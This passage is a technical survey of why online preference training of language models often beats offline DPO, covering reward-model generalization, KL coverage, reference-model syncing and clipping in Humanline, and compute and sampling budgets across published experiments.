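### Judging as the easier task

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model looks at the finished text, whereas a policy has to take every possible continuation into account at each token. Without a reference model, the score that the best policy gives to a partial response $y_{\le t}$ is

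$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\sum_{y\,\text{ that begins with }\,y_{\le t}}e^{r(x,y)}.$$

A simple reward $r$ can produce a complicated $Q$. If training tends to find simple functions from little data, the reward model will be close to a simple rule. The second stage then has to search only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage route finds the most likely policy in this smaller set if the policy class contains the optimal policy for the learned reward and that policy's implied reward also counts as simple. In the 2026 conference version, they say more directly that the two-stage route therefore needs less data.

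The team reports that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing the best of $N$ samples as one of equal size, and that a much larger one was no better. They take this as evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. The roughly constant gap is harder to interpret. With unlimited data the gap should disappear, because the pairs would determine the best policy everywhere. The team suggests that the dataset is far too small for this to happen. But the gap might also stay constant if choosing the best and worst of 25 samples gave the same benefit at every dataset size.

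One of the account's two predictions is that the lead should disappear when responses are only one token long. The policy then has no continuations to consider, and its best probabilities follow directly from the rewards, so judging a response should be about as hard as writing one. The team approximated this case with two-word summaries, using GPT-4o to write and rank the training pairs. Training the offline DPO policy for a further round with the reward model raised its win rate by at most about one point.

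The other prediction concerns a reward as complicated as the policy. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a human-written one. A reward model that had to judge by this measure without seeing the human summary would need to store the human summary for every post, and a model that had stored those summaries could write them out. In this test, the round with the reward model brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

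Both results agree with the predictions, but each has another possible cause. At a temperature of 0.1, 25 samples of a two-word summary probably include very few distinct summaries, so the best and worst may hardly differ. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with a text it couldn't see, so its labels may have been poor. Poor labels would not have helped even if writing were much harder than judging.

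### Wording as a rival explanation

Razin and colleagues agree that reward models generalize better than policies used as scorers, but they dispute that the difficulty of generation is the cause. They prove that a policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while hardly ever generating a correct one. Training need not raise its chance of generating a correct response by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$ and $\delta=0.15$, that factor is about 20, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of solving a problem could learn to rank solutions perfectly and still have at most about a 20-in-a-trillion chance of solving it.

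One experiment compared a reward model with a DPO policy on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Pythia-1B was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, once as a reward model and once with the DPO loss. On new networks, the reward model picked the valid route 98.0% of the time and the policy 99.3%, yet the policy never generated a valid route. Here, a large gap between recognizing and generating valid routes did not make the policy worse at recognizing them. Both scores are close to the maximum, however, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in how many examples each method needs.

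Their own explanation is that a policy learns about particular tokens, while a reward model learns about the network's internal representation of the whole response. The difference is clearest when responses are one token long and the network's internal layers stay fixed. Training the policy on a preference pair then changes only the output weights of those two tokens, so its accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%. The reward model adjusts a single set of weights that applies to every response, so it can rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations resemble those it trained on.

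In an experiment with four small models, Razin and colleagues trained reward models and policies to score statements of agreement above statements of disagreement. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models remained perfect, but the policies were right only about 2% of the time, so training had taught them to prefer the wrong paraphrase. With chat data and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, reward models were again more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses. The policies did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

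A policy's new summaries often make the same points as those in the preference dataset, but in different words. A reward model trained on that dataset can apply a preference to the new wording, and training on its labels then teaches the preference to the policy. This adds no human information, but the policy gains a generalization that it could not easily make by itself.

The two accounts differ on short responses. If wording is the cause, a reward model should keep an advantage even when there is nothing to plan. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO needs more data than a reward model also applies to short responses, since it requires only two tokens. The near-tie on two-word summaries therefore favours the idea that writing is the harder task, unless the samples were too alike to teach the policy anything.

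### Coverage and the missing penalty

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to the KL penalty. Offline DPO, like offline IPO, constrains the policy only on the stored responses, while a two-stage method can measure divergence from the reference on the policy's own samples. The paper describes the consequences in terms of coverage, defined here as the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ that any policy under consideration can reach. Offline DPO needs this ratio to be bounded for every such policy, whereas the two-stage method needs a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

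DPO can reach its lowest possible loss while giving substantial probability to responses that never appear in its data. Suppose that the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of about 50% each and a third response, C, one chance in a billion. People like A and B equally, and C never appears in the data. A DPO policy that gives A and B 40% each and C 20% has equal log ratios for A and B, so it minimizes the loss. At $\beta=0.05$, the rewards it implies for A and B are each wrong by only about 0.01. Yet its KL divergence from the reference model is about 3.6, and it would be infinite if the reference model gave C no probability at all.

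The two-stage method limits such drift if the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. The best policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty, and it can gain at most $2R$ in reward. Its KL divergence therefore can't exceed $2R/\beta$. With $\varepsilon$ as the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

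$$\text{offline DPO: } C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{two-stage method: } C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $C_{\text{all}}$ is the ratio's bound over all policies and $C_{\text{near}}$ its bound over the nearby ones. The second guarantee is never worse than the first, but it can still be weak, because even a small KL divergence allows a very large ratio for rare responses. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that an unlimited reward for C would defeat the two-stage method in the same way. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

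To repair DPO directly, they designed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and also samples fresh responses, which it uses only to estimate and reduce the KL divergence. Nobody labels these responses. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, the results were:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
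| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fresh samples can therefore raise the win rate by four to six points without a reward model. Unlike the samples in SPIN, they provide a training signal, because the penalty weights each one by how far its probability has moved from the reference. A larger $\beta$ or earlier stopping might achieve some of this gain offline, since the DPO runs had drifted much further from the reference. HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work with a similar setup.

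Swamy and colleagues, who include three members of that team, accept that the penalty contributes but argue that it can't explain the whole gap. They point to HyPO's remaining deficit, to the success of methods with no reference model, and to tasks where online training wins even though staying near the reference isn't useful. They also argue that their own two arms used the same regularizer, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the responses in its training data. Those responses came from assorted other models in the offline arm and from the starting model in the other arm, where the same formula may therefore have kept the policy near the reference much more effectively.

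### A reward peak far from the starting model

According to Tajwar and colleagues, the value of fresh samples depends on how often the starting model writes the best responses. If it writes them often, stored samples will include good examples. If it rarely does, the policy has to move towards them in stages, and samples from its latest version provide examples of the next stage.

The first test used an artificial problem in which each response is a sequence of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. With the total number of samples fixed, drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches rarely. The difference was substantial when the highest rewards lay among unlikely responses and much smaller when they lay among likely ones. Since every run used the true reward, the advantage of frequent sampling can't be due to a reward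 model being easy to learn or generalizing well.

The next experiments used PPO to train language models against reward models fitted to preference pairs. In one task the shortest response was best, although the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. More frequent sampling led to shorter responses and faster progress. In another task the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the dataset, and the frequency of sampling made little difference. A third task also rewarded brevity, but its reward model was trained on pairs made mostly from truncated responses, which the starting model would rarely write. Frequent sampling helped again, and the gaps in the reward model's scores were wider.

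Swamy and colleagues reply that such explanations assume, without justification, that reward models generalize better than policies beyond the training data, even though both have the same starting point and data. This objection is fair for a comparison between PPO and offline DPO, but it doesn't apply to the comparisons of sampling frequency, in which every run had the same reward or reward model and only the age of the samples changed.

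The location of the best responses may also explain the ROUGE-L result. ROUGE-L measures resemblance to the preferred summaries in the dataset, and supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to imitate the style of human summaries. The best responses may therefore have been close to what the starting model wrote, in which case Tajwar and colleagues would expect fresh samples to add little.

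### The source of the samples against the reward model

Swamy and colleagues ran the most informative test of where the gap comes from, although they designed it to find out whether reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. Reward models often train on a wider range of data than policies, so they built a narrow dataset by sampling two summaries of each post from the SFT model and having GPT-4o pick the better one. The table compares this experiment with their others.

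| Experiment | Source of the offline pairs | Labeler of the offline pairs | Result of a round with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | Assorted earlier policies | People | From the SFT model, better than offline DPO; from the offline DPO policy, a further gain |
| Ordinary summaries, narrow data | The SFT model, two samples | GPT-4o | From the SFT model, level with offline DPO; from the offline DPO policy, a gain |
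| Two-word summaries | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | From the offline DPO policy, a gain of about one point at most |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | The SFT model, best and worst of 25 | ROUGE-L | From the offline DPO policy, no gain |

With the narrow data, the reward-model arm lost its lead over offline DPO when both arms started from the SFT model. The team finds this unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling samples of the kind that GPT-4o had already labelled. But summaries were still as hard to write and as easy to judge as before, so if easier judging were enough to produce the lead, the reward-model arm should have kept it. The simplest reading is that much of the original lead came from replacing other models' summaries with the starting model's own.

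That reading isn't secure, because the arms still differed in two ways. The reward-model arm trained on the best and worst of 25 samples, which usually contrast more than two samples do. The offline arm used labels directly from GPT-4o, which was also the judge, while the reward-model arm had only an approximation of those labels. The reward model may have helped enough to offset its own errors.

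The gain from the second round suggests that samples from an improved policy are more useful than more samples from the starting model. Results from Tajwar and colleagues also support this. In their task with short responses, DPO with continued sampling learned faster and ended at a better policy than offline DPO, even though the preference data overlapped heavily with the starting model's output. For the narrow dataset, however, Swamy and colleagues did not run a second offline pass as a control, so some of the gain may come from extra training or from the new reference model.

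Shi and colleagues interpret these experiments differently. They cite small gains from online DPO with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as a sign that the policy was too limited to represent the best solution, a problem that better sampling can't fix. Such a limit could explain why the two arms performed similarly, but not why the policy trained on narrow data improved again in the next round.

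The ROUGE-L experiment is a weak test of the judging account for the same reason. Its offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples from the SFT model, ranked by the true measure. The offline arm therefore used the same selection rule as the reward-model arm but had better labels, so a lead for the reward model would have been surprising under almost any theory.

Tang and colleagues found a gap with only two responses per prompt, so choosing from 25 samples isn't necessary for one. Two further runs would show how much the selection and the reward model each contributed on Reddit summaries. One would train offline DPO on the stored pairs after relabelling them with the reward model. The other would draw two samples per post from the SFT model instead of 25. If relabelling the stored pairs recovered most of the 10 to 12 points, the gain would be mainly due to the reward model.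 If relabelling recovered few of them and two fresh samples recovered most, the gain would be mainly due to the source of the responses.

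## Updates to the reference model and clipping

Online training often changes the loss as well as the data. Offline DPO usually keeps a fixed reference model and does not clip its log ratios, whereas PPO and GRPO clip the probability ratio between the current policy and a recent copy of it. Many online versions of DPO also update the reference model during training. When an online method beats offline DPO, the newer reference or the clipping may account for part of the lead.

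Some online runs fail without these changes. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on mathematics with a fixed reference model, the responses became extremely short and the reward on held-out problems fell. Shorter answers were more likely to be correct at the start of training, and in the unstable run the model learned to shorten its answers too much. Runs that updated the reference model avoided the collapse, but only the online runs in that comparison received these updates.

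### Two changes to offline training

In *Humanline*, which first appeared in 2025 and was part of the ICLR conference in 2026, Liu and colleagues added both features to offline training. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy and the reference model each assign a probability to every token of the stored responses. The program takes the log ratio for each token and clips it to lie between −1.5 and 1.5.
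2. The program computes the loss from the clipped values, and then the gradient.
3. On every $k$-th step, it copies the policy's current weights into the reference model.
4. The optimizer updates the policy.

Because the copy comes before the update, at $k=1$ the reference is always one update behind the policy. For DPO, the log ratio of a whole response becomes

$$\tilde g(y)=\sum_t \operatorname{clip}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-1.5,\,1.5\Big).$$

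The clipping limits correspond to probability ratios of 0.22 and 4.48. If a token's probability is 2% under the reference and 20% under the policy, the loss uses a ratio of 4.48 instead of 10, and the token contributes nothing to the gradient. At $k=1$, clipping affects a token only if one update has changed its probability by more than a factor of about 4.5, which is most likely for tokens that were initially improbable. GRPO already clips ratios inside its loss, so its modified version clips them twice.

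Refreshing the reference also changes how much each pair contributes to the gradient. DPO weights a pair by $\sigma(-\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)])$, so at $\beta=0.1$ a pair whose log ratios differ by 30 has a weight of about 0.05. Copying the policy into the reference resets the difference to zero and the weight to 0.5, so the policy keeps learning from pairs it already separates well. The loss then restrains only the policy's movement since the last copy, rather than its total distance from the starting model.

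### The argument from prospect theory

Liu and colleagues arrived at these changes through prospect theory, a behavioural economics account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues treat a response's log ratio as an outcome, like a sum of money. They argue that training should sample each response as often as people perceive the policy to produce it, and that samples from the current policy come closer to this than stored responses do. They also prove that PPO's clipped term is a limiting case of a sampling rule that imitates how people distort probabilities.

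The argument assumes that people misjudge a language model's probabilities in the same way they misjudge the odds of a gamble, but the team did not measure this. The experiments compare training procedures, so their results hold whether or not this assumption is correct.

### Results on instruction following

The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with DPO, GRPO and KTO. KTO is a loss that uses single responses marked good or bad. In both the online and offline arms, the reward model ArmoRM scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. The arms trained on about the same number of examples, but the online arm used 22% more prompts because it discarded pairs with nearly equal scores. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with uncorrected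 win rates in brackets. "Modified" means that both changes were applied, with $k=1$.

| Loss | Offline | Offline, modified | Online | Online, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) | 22.8 (18.8) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) | 26.8 (23.6) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) | 26.1 (21.6) |

Online training produced length-controlled win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. The modified offline runs closed that gap, and with GRPO they were more than six times faster than online training. The same changes added at most 1.9 points to the online runs.

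The ordinary online runs sampled new responses every 32 updates and reloaded the reference model from the policy at the same time, whereas the ordinary offline runs did neither. The fairer comparison is between the two modified columns, where both arms refresh the reference and clip in the same way. The online lead averages 1.2 points in that comparison and 7.2 points between the ordinary versions. Most of the original lead therefore disappears once both arms use the same loss. A modest lead could remain, since the standard error of the modified offline DPO result alone is about 1.4 points.

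The length correction matters a great deal here. Without it, the average online lead falls only from 6.2 points to 3.7. The modified offline KTO policy wrote answers 19% shorter than the online policy's, and its uncorrected win rate was barely higher than ordinary offline KTO's. With GRPO, the answers were only 3% shorter, and most of the gap closed even without the correction.

The largest gap, for GRPO, is probably due partly to how Liu and colleagues adapted the online method for offline training. Ordinary GRPO stops rewarding a token once its probability ratio leaves a narrow range. With a fixed reference, more tokens leave that range and stop contributing to the gradient as the policy moves away from the starting model. For the offline run, the team widened the range from 0.15 to 0.50 on either side of 1, but they still measured the ratio against the starting model.

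In an ablation that removed one change at a time, syncing accounted for most of the gain. The policy did no better without syncing than under ordinary offline training, and it fell short of the online policy when only clipping was removed. For GRPO, copying the policy every four steps worked as well as copying it at every step, but performance declined at longer intervals.

The team also changed the learning rate or the limit on gradient size between some versions. Online DPO and KTO used half the offline learning rate, and modified offline KTO had four times the gradient limit of the ordinary version. But the listed settings for offline DPO were identical with and without the changes, so retuning can't explain its gain of 6.8 points.

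### Old responses in mathematics

Liu and colleagues then tested how rarely a policy can sample when a program checks its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. A run that sampled 64 times as much data every 64 steps did significantly worse than one that sampled at every step, although both used the same amount of data.

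With syncing and clipping, the run with rare sampling matched the online run's reward within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, both runs solved 59.3% (± 1.9 points) of the MATH-500 problems. Copying the policy into the reference model at every step made the reward collapse in this experiment, so the team copied it every 12 to 24 steps.

This is semi-online training, because the policy still generates new responses throughout, so the result provides no evidence about training on a fixed dataset. It is consistent with Meta's mathematics results, where training on old responses also succeeded with a moving reference model.

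Work on asynchronous training, in which one set of processors generates responses while another updates the policy, suggests a mechanism that needs no psychology. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, points out that a single clipped ratio mixes two quantities: how far the policy has moved since it wrote the response, and how far the current update is moving it. Old responses can then trigger clipping at many tokens before the update has changed anything, which slows training. The remedy is to split the ratio,

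$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{behave}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{behave}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{behave}}$ wrote the response and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a more recent copy of the policy. Clipping applies to the first factor, and the second corrects for the age of the response. Syncing in *Humanline* has a similar effect on the first factor, since it measures movement from a recent copy, but it leaves out the second.

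Other recipes do the reverse. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese coding model, drops $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It measures the ratio against the policy that generated the tokens, ignores tokens whose ratio is too high or too low, and discards responses from policies that are too old. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two-sided rule and reports stable training over thousands of steps. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) lists further variants, including some that cap extreme ratios and others that discard the updates containing them. Two papers that describe their method as online, clipped reinforcement learning may therefore treat a token from an old policy differently.

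Ethayarajh, who worked on *Humanline*, regards GLM-5 as a combination of online and humanline training, according to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*. The rule in the GLM-5 report resembles the clipping half of *Humanline* but not the syncing half, which produced most of the gain.

### Other methods with a moving reference

Updating the reference model during offline training is an older idea. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of doing it, either blending the policy's weights into the reference at every step or copying them across at fixed intervals. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B base model, copying every 32 steps gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.2% for ordinary DPO in another team's run of the same setup. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct,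 the gain was smaller, from 40.3% to 42.8%. The study had no online arm, so its results show how much a fixed reference can lower an offline run's win rate, but not how much of an online method's lead it explains.

Updating the reference model and lowering $\beta$ both loosen the restraint on the policy, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ alone did not produce the same gains. They tried a range of $\beta$ values with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. At high KL divergence from the SFT model, the policies with updated references scored better on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness than ordinary DPO policies at the same divergence, and their peak scores were higher.

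Liu and colleagues report that this style of syncing, which copies the policy after the update instead of before it, does much worse than their own. Their test doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because they copied the policy every 1,024 steps in this style and at every step in their own. The 1,024-step interval is also puzzling, because one pass through 10,000 pairs with a batch size of 32 takes only about 312 steps, so the first copy would come after the end of a single pass. Perhaps the figure counts examples, in which case the interval was 32 steps.

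Online training can gain from a better reference as well. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replaced GRPO's fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

This and a new way of estimating the KL penalty together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the OlympiadBench mathematics problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. Liu and colleagues may have found smaller gains online because their online runs already refreshed the reference every 32 steps. A study that updated the reference only in its offline runs could therefore understate the benefit of online training.

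Zhang and Ba's analysis may also explain the collapse at $k=1$. With $\eta=0$, their reference is the policy from one update earlier, as in *Humanline* at $k=1$. They show that training is stable only if $\alpha\beta\lambda<1+\eta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ the greatest sensitivity of the policy's output to its weights. The limit at $\eta=0$ is about half the limit for a very slow reference, where $\eta$ is near 1. The derivation covers policy gradients with an explicit KL penalty and assumes that conditions change slowly, so it is only suggestive for the other losses.

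### Whether a moving reference can replace fresh samples

The offline data in *Humanline* were unusually suitable. Liu and colleagues describe them as off-policy, but the responses behind the main results were generated by a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model from which the policy started. The policy was therefore trained on a single round of samples from its own initial version. The result also held when Gemma-2-9B generated the responses, with the modified offline runs scoring between 22.2 and 26.3, close to the online runs in the table.

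The team divided the offline data into quarters by the responses' average log probability per token under the starting model. Training on the lowest quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Even in that quarter, the averages ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 36% to 70%. Text by people or by very different models may well fall below that range. The lowest quarter may also have contained worse responses or harder prompts, so the test doesn't show that low probability itself caused the worse results.

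Matching online training was harder with a larger policy. When Gemma-2-27B trained on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, syncing and clipping raised its length-controlled win rate from 48.6% to 56.3%, still 10 points short of online DPO. With responses from Gemma-2-9B, they raised it to 67.5%, level with the online run's 66.5%, though the win rate without length control was 61.4%, against 74.2% for the online run. Liu and colleagues call the match with online training an empirical regularity and offer no guarantee of it.

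So the study supports replacing repeated sampling with a moving reference, clipping and responses that the policy could plausibly have written. But sampling can still matter, because other experiments found gaps that reference updates can't explain. Tang and colleagues' shuffled runs used the same loss and labels as the online run but did worse on most tasks. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, online DPO had a large lead even though every arm kept a fixed reference. A moving reference might have narrowed that lead, but neither team tried one in those experiments. None of the online runs in *Humanline* kept the reference fixed, so we can't tell from them how much fresh samples alone would have achieved.

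## Compute, samples and other budgets

Liu and colleagues took care to train their online and offline policies on the same number of examples. An "equal budget" can also mean equal gradient steps, prompts, distinct responses, labeler calls, human labels, arithmetic operations, hours or KL divergence from the starting model. Matching one of these usually leaves others unequal, as the instruction-following runs of Liu and colleagues illustrate:

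| Budget | Offline arm | Online arm |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs trained on | 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Gradient steps (DPO) | About 310 | About 315 |
| Prompts | 10,000 | 12,288 |
| Responses generated during training | 0 | About 98,000 |
| Reward-model calls during training | 0 | About 98,000 |
| New human labels | 0 | 0 |
| Relative wall-clock time (GRPO) | 1 | More than 12 |

The offline arm's counts are zero only because counting starts when training begins. By then, several responses to each offline prompt had already been sampled and scored with the reward model.

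Labeler calls are also easy to confuse with human labels, although a call to a reward model takes a little computation and a human comparison takes somebody's time. If an online run's reward model was fitted to the offline pairs, the online run uses no more human labels than the offline run does, however many responses the reward model scores.

### The arithmetic of one preference pair

A network with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token it processes or generates, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Computing the gradient takes about $4N$ more, so training takes about $6N$ operations per token. DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities, which adds $2N$.

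If responses are 500 tokens long and prompts are ignored, a pair has 1,000 tokens, and offline DPO requires about $8{,}000N$ operations to train on it. The online arm generates eight candidates for each pair, or 4,000 tokens, which takes $8{,}000N$ operations. Scoring them with a reward model of the same size takes another $8{,}000N$. Including training, the online pair therefore requires $24{,}000N$ operations, three times as many as the offline one.

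With $k$ candidates per prompt, a reward model $\rho$ times the size of the policy, and $E$ updates on each pair, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\text{online cost}}{\text{offline cost}}=1+\frac{k(1+\rho)}{8E}.$$

| Candidates per prompt | Reward model relative to policy | Uses of each pair | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Same size | 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Same size | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | Same size | 4 | 1.5 |
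| 25 | Same size | 1 | 7.3 |
| 8 | Ten times larger | 1 | 12.0 |
| 8 | Answer checker of negligible cost | 1 | 2.0 |

The design of the online arm matters as much as its being online. Using each pair four times halves the compute the basic recipe needs, but the later uses train the policy on responses from an earlier version of itself. A very large labeler can account for most of the compute even when the policy is small.

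This calculation leaves out the compute needed to produce the offline arm's data, which is reasonable if the dataset already exists and the laboratory would use it anyway. If the laboratory samples eight candidates from the starting model and scores them just for the offline run, the calculation should add the same $16{,}000N$ per pair to that run. The two arms then use equal compute with a single pass over the data. With three passes, the offline arm samples and scores its responses once while the online arm does so three times, so the online arm uses 1.8 times as much compute.

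The same rule should apply to the reward model. Training one takes about $6{,}000N$ FLOPs for each preference pair of this length, and a laboratory that trains it only for the online arm should count that compute in the online arm's budget. A downloaded reward model, like a downloaded dataset, should add nothing to the budget.

An offline arm given the same compute as the online arm will have some left over. It could use the remainder for further passes, such as the second offline pass that Swamy and colleagues ran as a control, or for a larger policy or a wider choice of candidates. Extra passes may only cause overfitting, so a compute-matched comparison should let the offline arm use its compute in whichever way works best.

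### Why generation takes so long

Liu and colleagues measured their twelvefold difference on four H100 processors over five random seeds, without overlapping generation and training. They sampled eight responses per prompt and discarded about 18% of the prompts, so each pair needed nearly ten responses. If the reward model was about as large as the policy, the formula for counting operations predicts a ratio of only about 3.5.

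Most of the discrepancy probably comes from how language models generate text. During training, the whole response already exists, so the processor can work on all its tokens at once. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. An 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read that much, but only about 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. It would have to generate about 300 responses in parallel to keep its arithmetic units busy, and each response also needs memory for its own earlier tokens.

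Responses also finish at different times, so processors that have finished short answers sit idle until the longest one in the batch is done. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, reports that generation takes over 70% of total training time in typical systems and identifies very long answers as a major source of idle hardware. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that reasoning models make the bottleneck much worse, because a single answer can be 10,000 to 100,000 tokens long.

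Generation speed also depends heavily on software. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face's transformers, a popular training library, with vLLM, a library built for generation. vLLM generated 128-token responses from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times faster, and its advantage grew with model size. A reported time ratio between online and offline training may therefore reflect the team's generation software as much as the algorithms.

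Operations that involve hardly any computation can also slow offline training. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, copying the policy's weights into the reference model at every step nearly doubled the time that offline GRPO took.

An algorithm with slower updates can still converge sooner. Tajwar and colleagues timed their runs until they converged. On the task where the shortest response was best, online DPO reached the solution in 0.4 hours and offline DPO in 1.3 hours. PPO took 4.8 hours and still wrote responses of about 20 tokens. On another task that rewarded brevity, offline DPO converged in 0.12 hours and online DPO in 0.4, but offline DPO's responses averaged 12 tokens while online DPO's were empty. Comparing convergence times is fair only if both runs reach equally good policies. These tasks also favour online training, since short responses are quick to generate.

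### What asynchronous training changes

In ordinary online training, the generator and the trainer alternate. In asynchronous training they run at the same time, so the policy trains on one batch while a slightly older copy of it generates the next. The number of operations stays the same, but the processors spend less time idle.

Suppose two groups of processors take turns, one generating for 70 minutes and the other training for 30. Overlapping the two stages completely cuts the 100 minutes to 70, which makes the whole run about 1.4 times as fast. Overlap alone can at most double the speed, and only when the stages take equally long. Moving processors from training to generation can help further. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and 8 for generation. They point out that a semi-online run can write all the responses for an interval in parallel, because the generator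 doesn't change until the next refresh.

Noukhovitch and colleagues found that asynchronous training matched the final performance of synchronous training while running about 25% faster with a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model and about 40% faster with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. To test how well training tolerates old responses, they generated up to 64 batches at once and then performed one update on each. Every run had 256 updates of 512 examples. Performance fell as the responses got older, but generating two batches at a time worked almost as well as generating one. Online DPO tolerated old responses better than PPO did, and larger policies tolerated them better than smaller ones, but a larger reward model made no difference.

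Later systems reduce the harm from old responses in different ways. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports a negligible drop in performance compared with fully on-policy training when the training loss corrects for the age of the data. *Stable Asynchrony* lowers the learning rate when a few responses with extreme probability ratios dominate a batch. On a long task involving tool use, it matched the performance of synchronous training and ran 2.5 times as fast. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids stale data. Its trainer computes gradients on responses as they arrive but updates the weights only after the whole batch is complete, so every response comes from the current policy. The speedup can be more than twofold because the trainer no longer waits for the slowest response in each generation batch.

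The Humanline timing applies to one way of running online GRPO. An asynchronous version would narrow the twelvefold difference, though a twofold speedup would still leave it about sixfold. Many asynchronous runs are semi-online in practice, so a study that gives offline and online training equal hours may be testing a slightly stale form of online training.

### What a KL budget equalizes

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL, so that their output distributions had moved equally far from the same starting point. This suits a study of over-optimization, because a proxy reward model tends to become less reliable as the policy drifts. Curves of win rate against KL show how much a policy gained for its drift, but not how much compute or how many samples it used.

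In the staleness experiment by Noukhovitch and colleagues, PPO runs on fresh and old responses fell on the same general curve of win rate against KL, but the runs on old responses moved along it more slowly. Comparing the runs at equal KL therefore makes them look equally good, even though the run on fresh responses is clearly ahead after the same number of updates.

Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model can also have changed in very different ways. Suppose a policy starts every response with a stock phrase that the reference model would use once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise writes as before. Its KL divergence is $\log 1000$, about 6.9. Choosing the best of $n$ responses from the reference model gives a divergence of about $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for $n=1000$. A useless stock phrase can therefore use more of the KL budget than choosing the best of 1,000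 responses.

Response length also complicates the comparison, because the KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. A policy that departs from the reference by an average of 0.02 per token has a KL of 2 if it writes 100 tokens and 10 if it writes 500. In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, answers generally grew longer during online and semi-online training as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. The same per-token change adds more KL in a longer answer, so a limit on total KL leaves less room for change at each token. Dividing KL by length would remove this effect, but would also make drift in long answers easier to miss.

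Studies can also measure KL differently, so curves from two papers with "KL" on the horizontal axis may not be comparable. Noukhovitch and colleagues approximated KL by the SFT model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which measures how surprising the SFT model finds them. True KL also depends on how varied the policy's responses are. If a policy collapses onto the single most likely response, perplexity falls while true KL rises.

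### Comparisons with equal labels or compute

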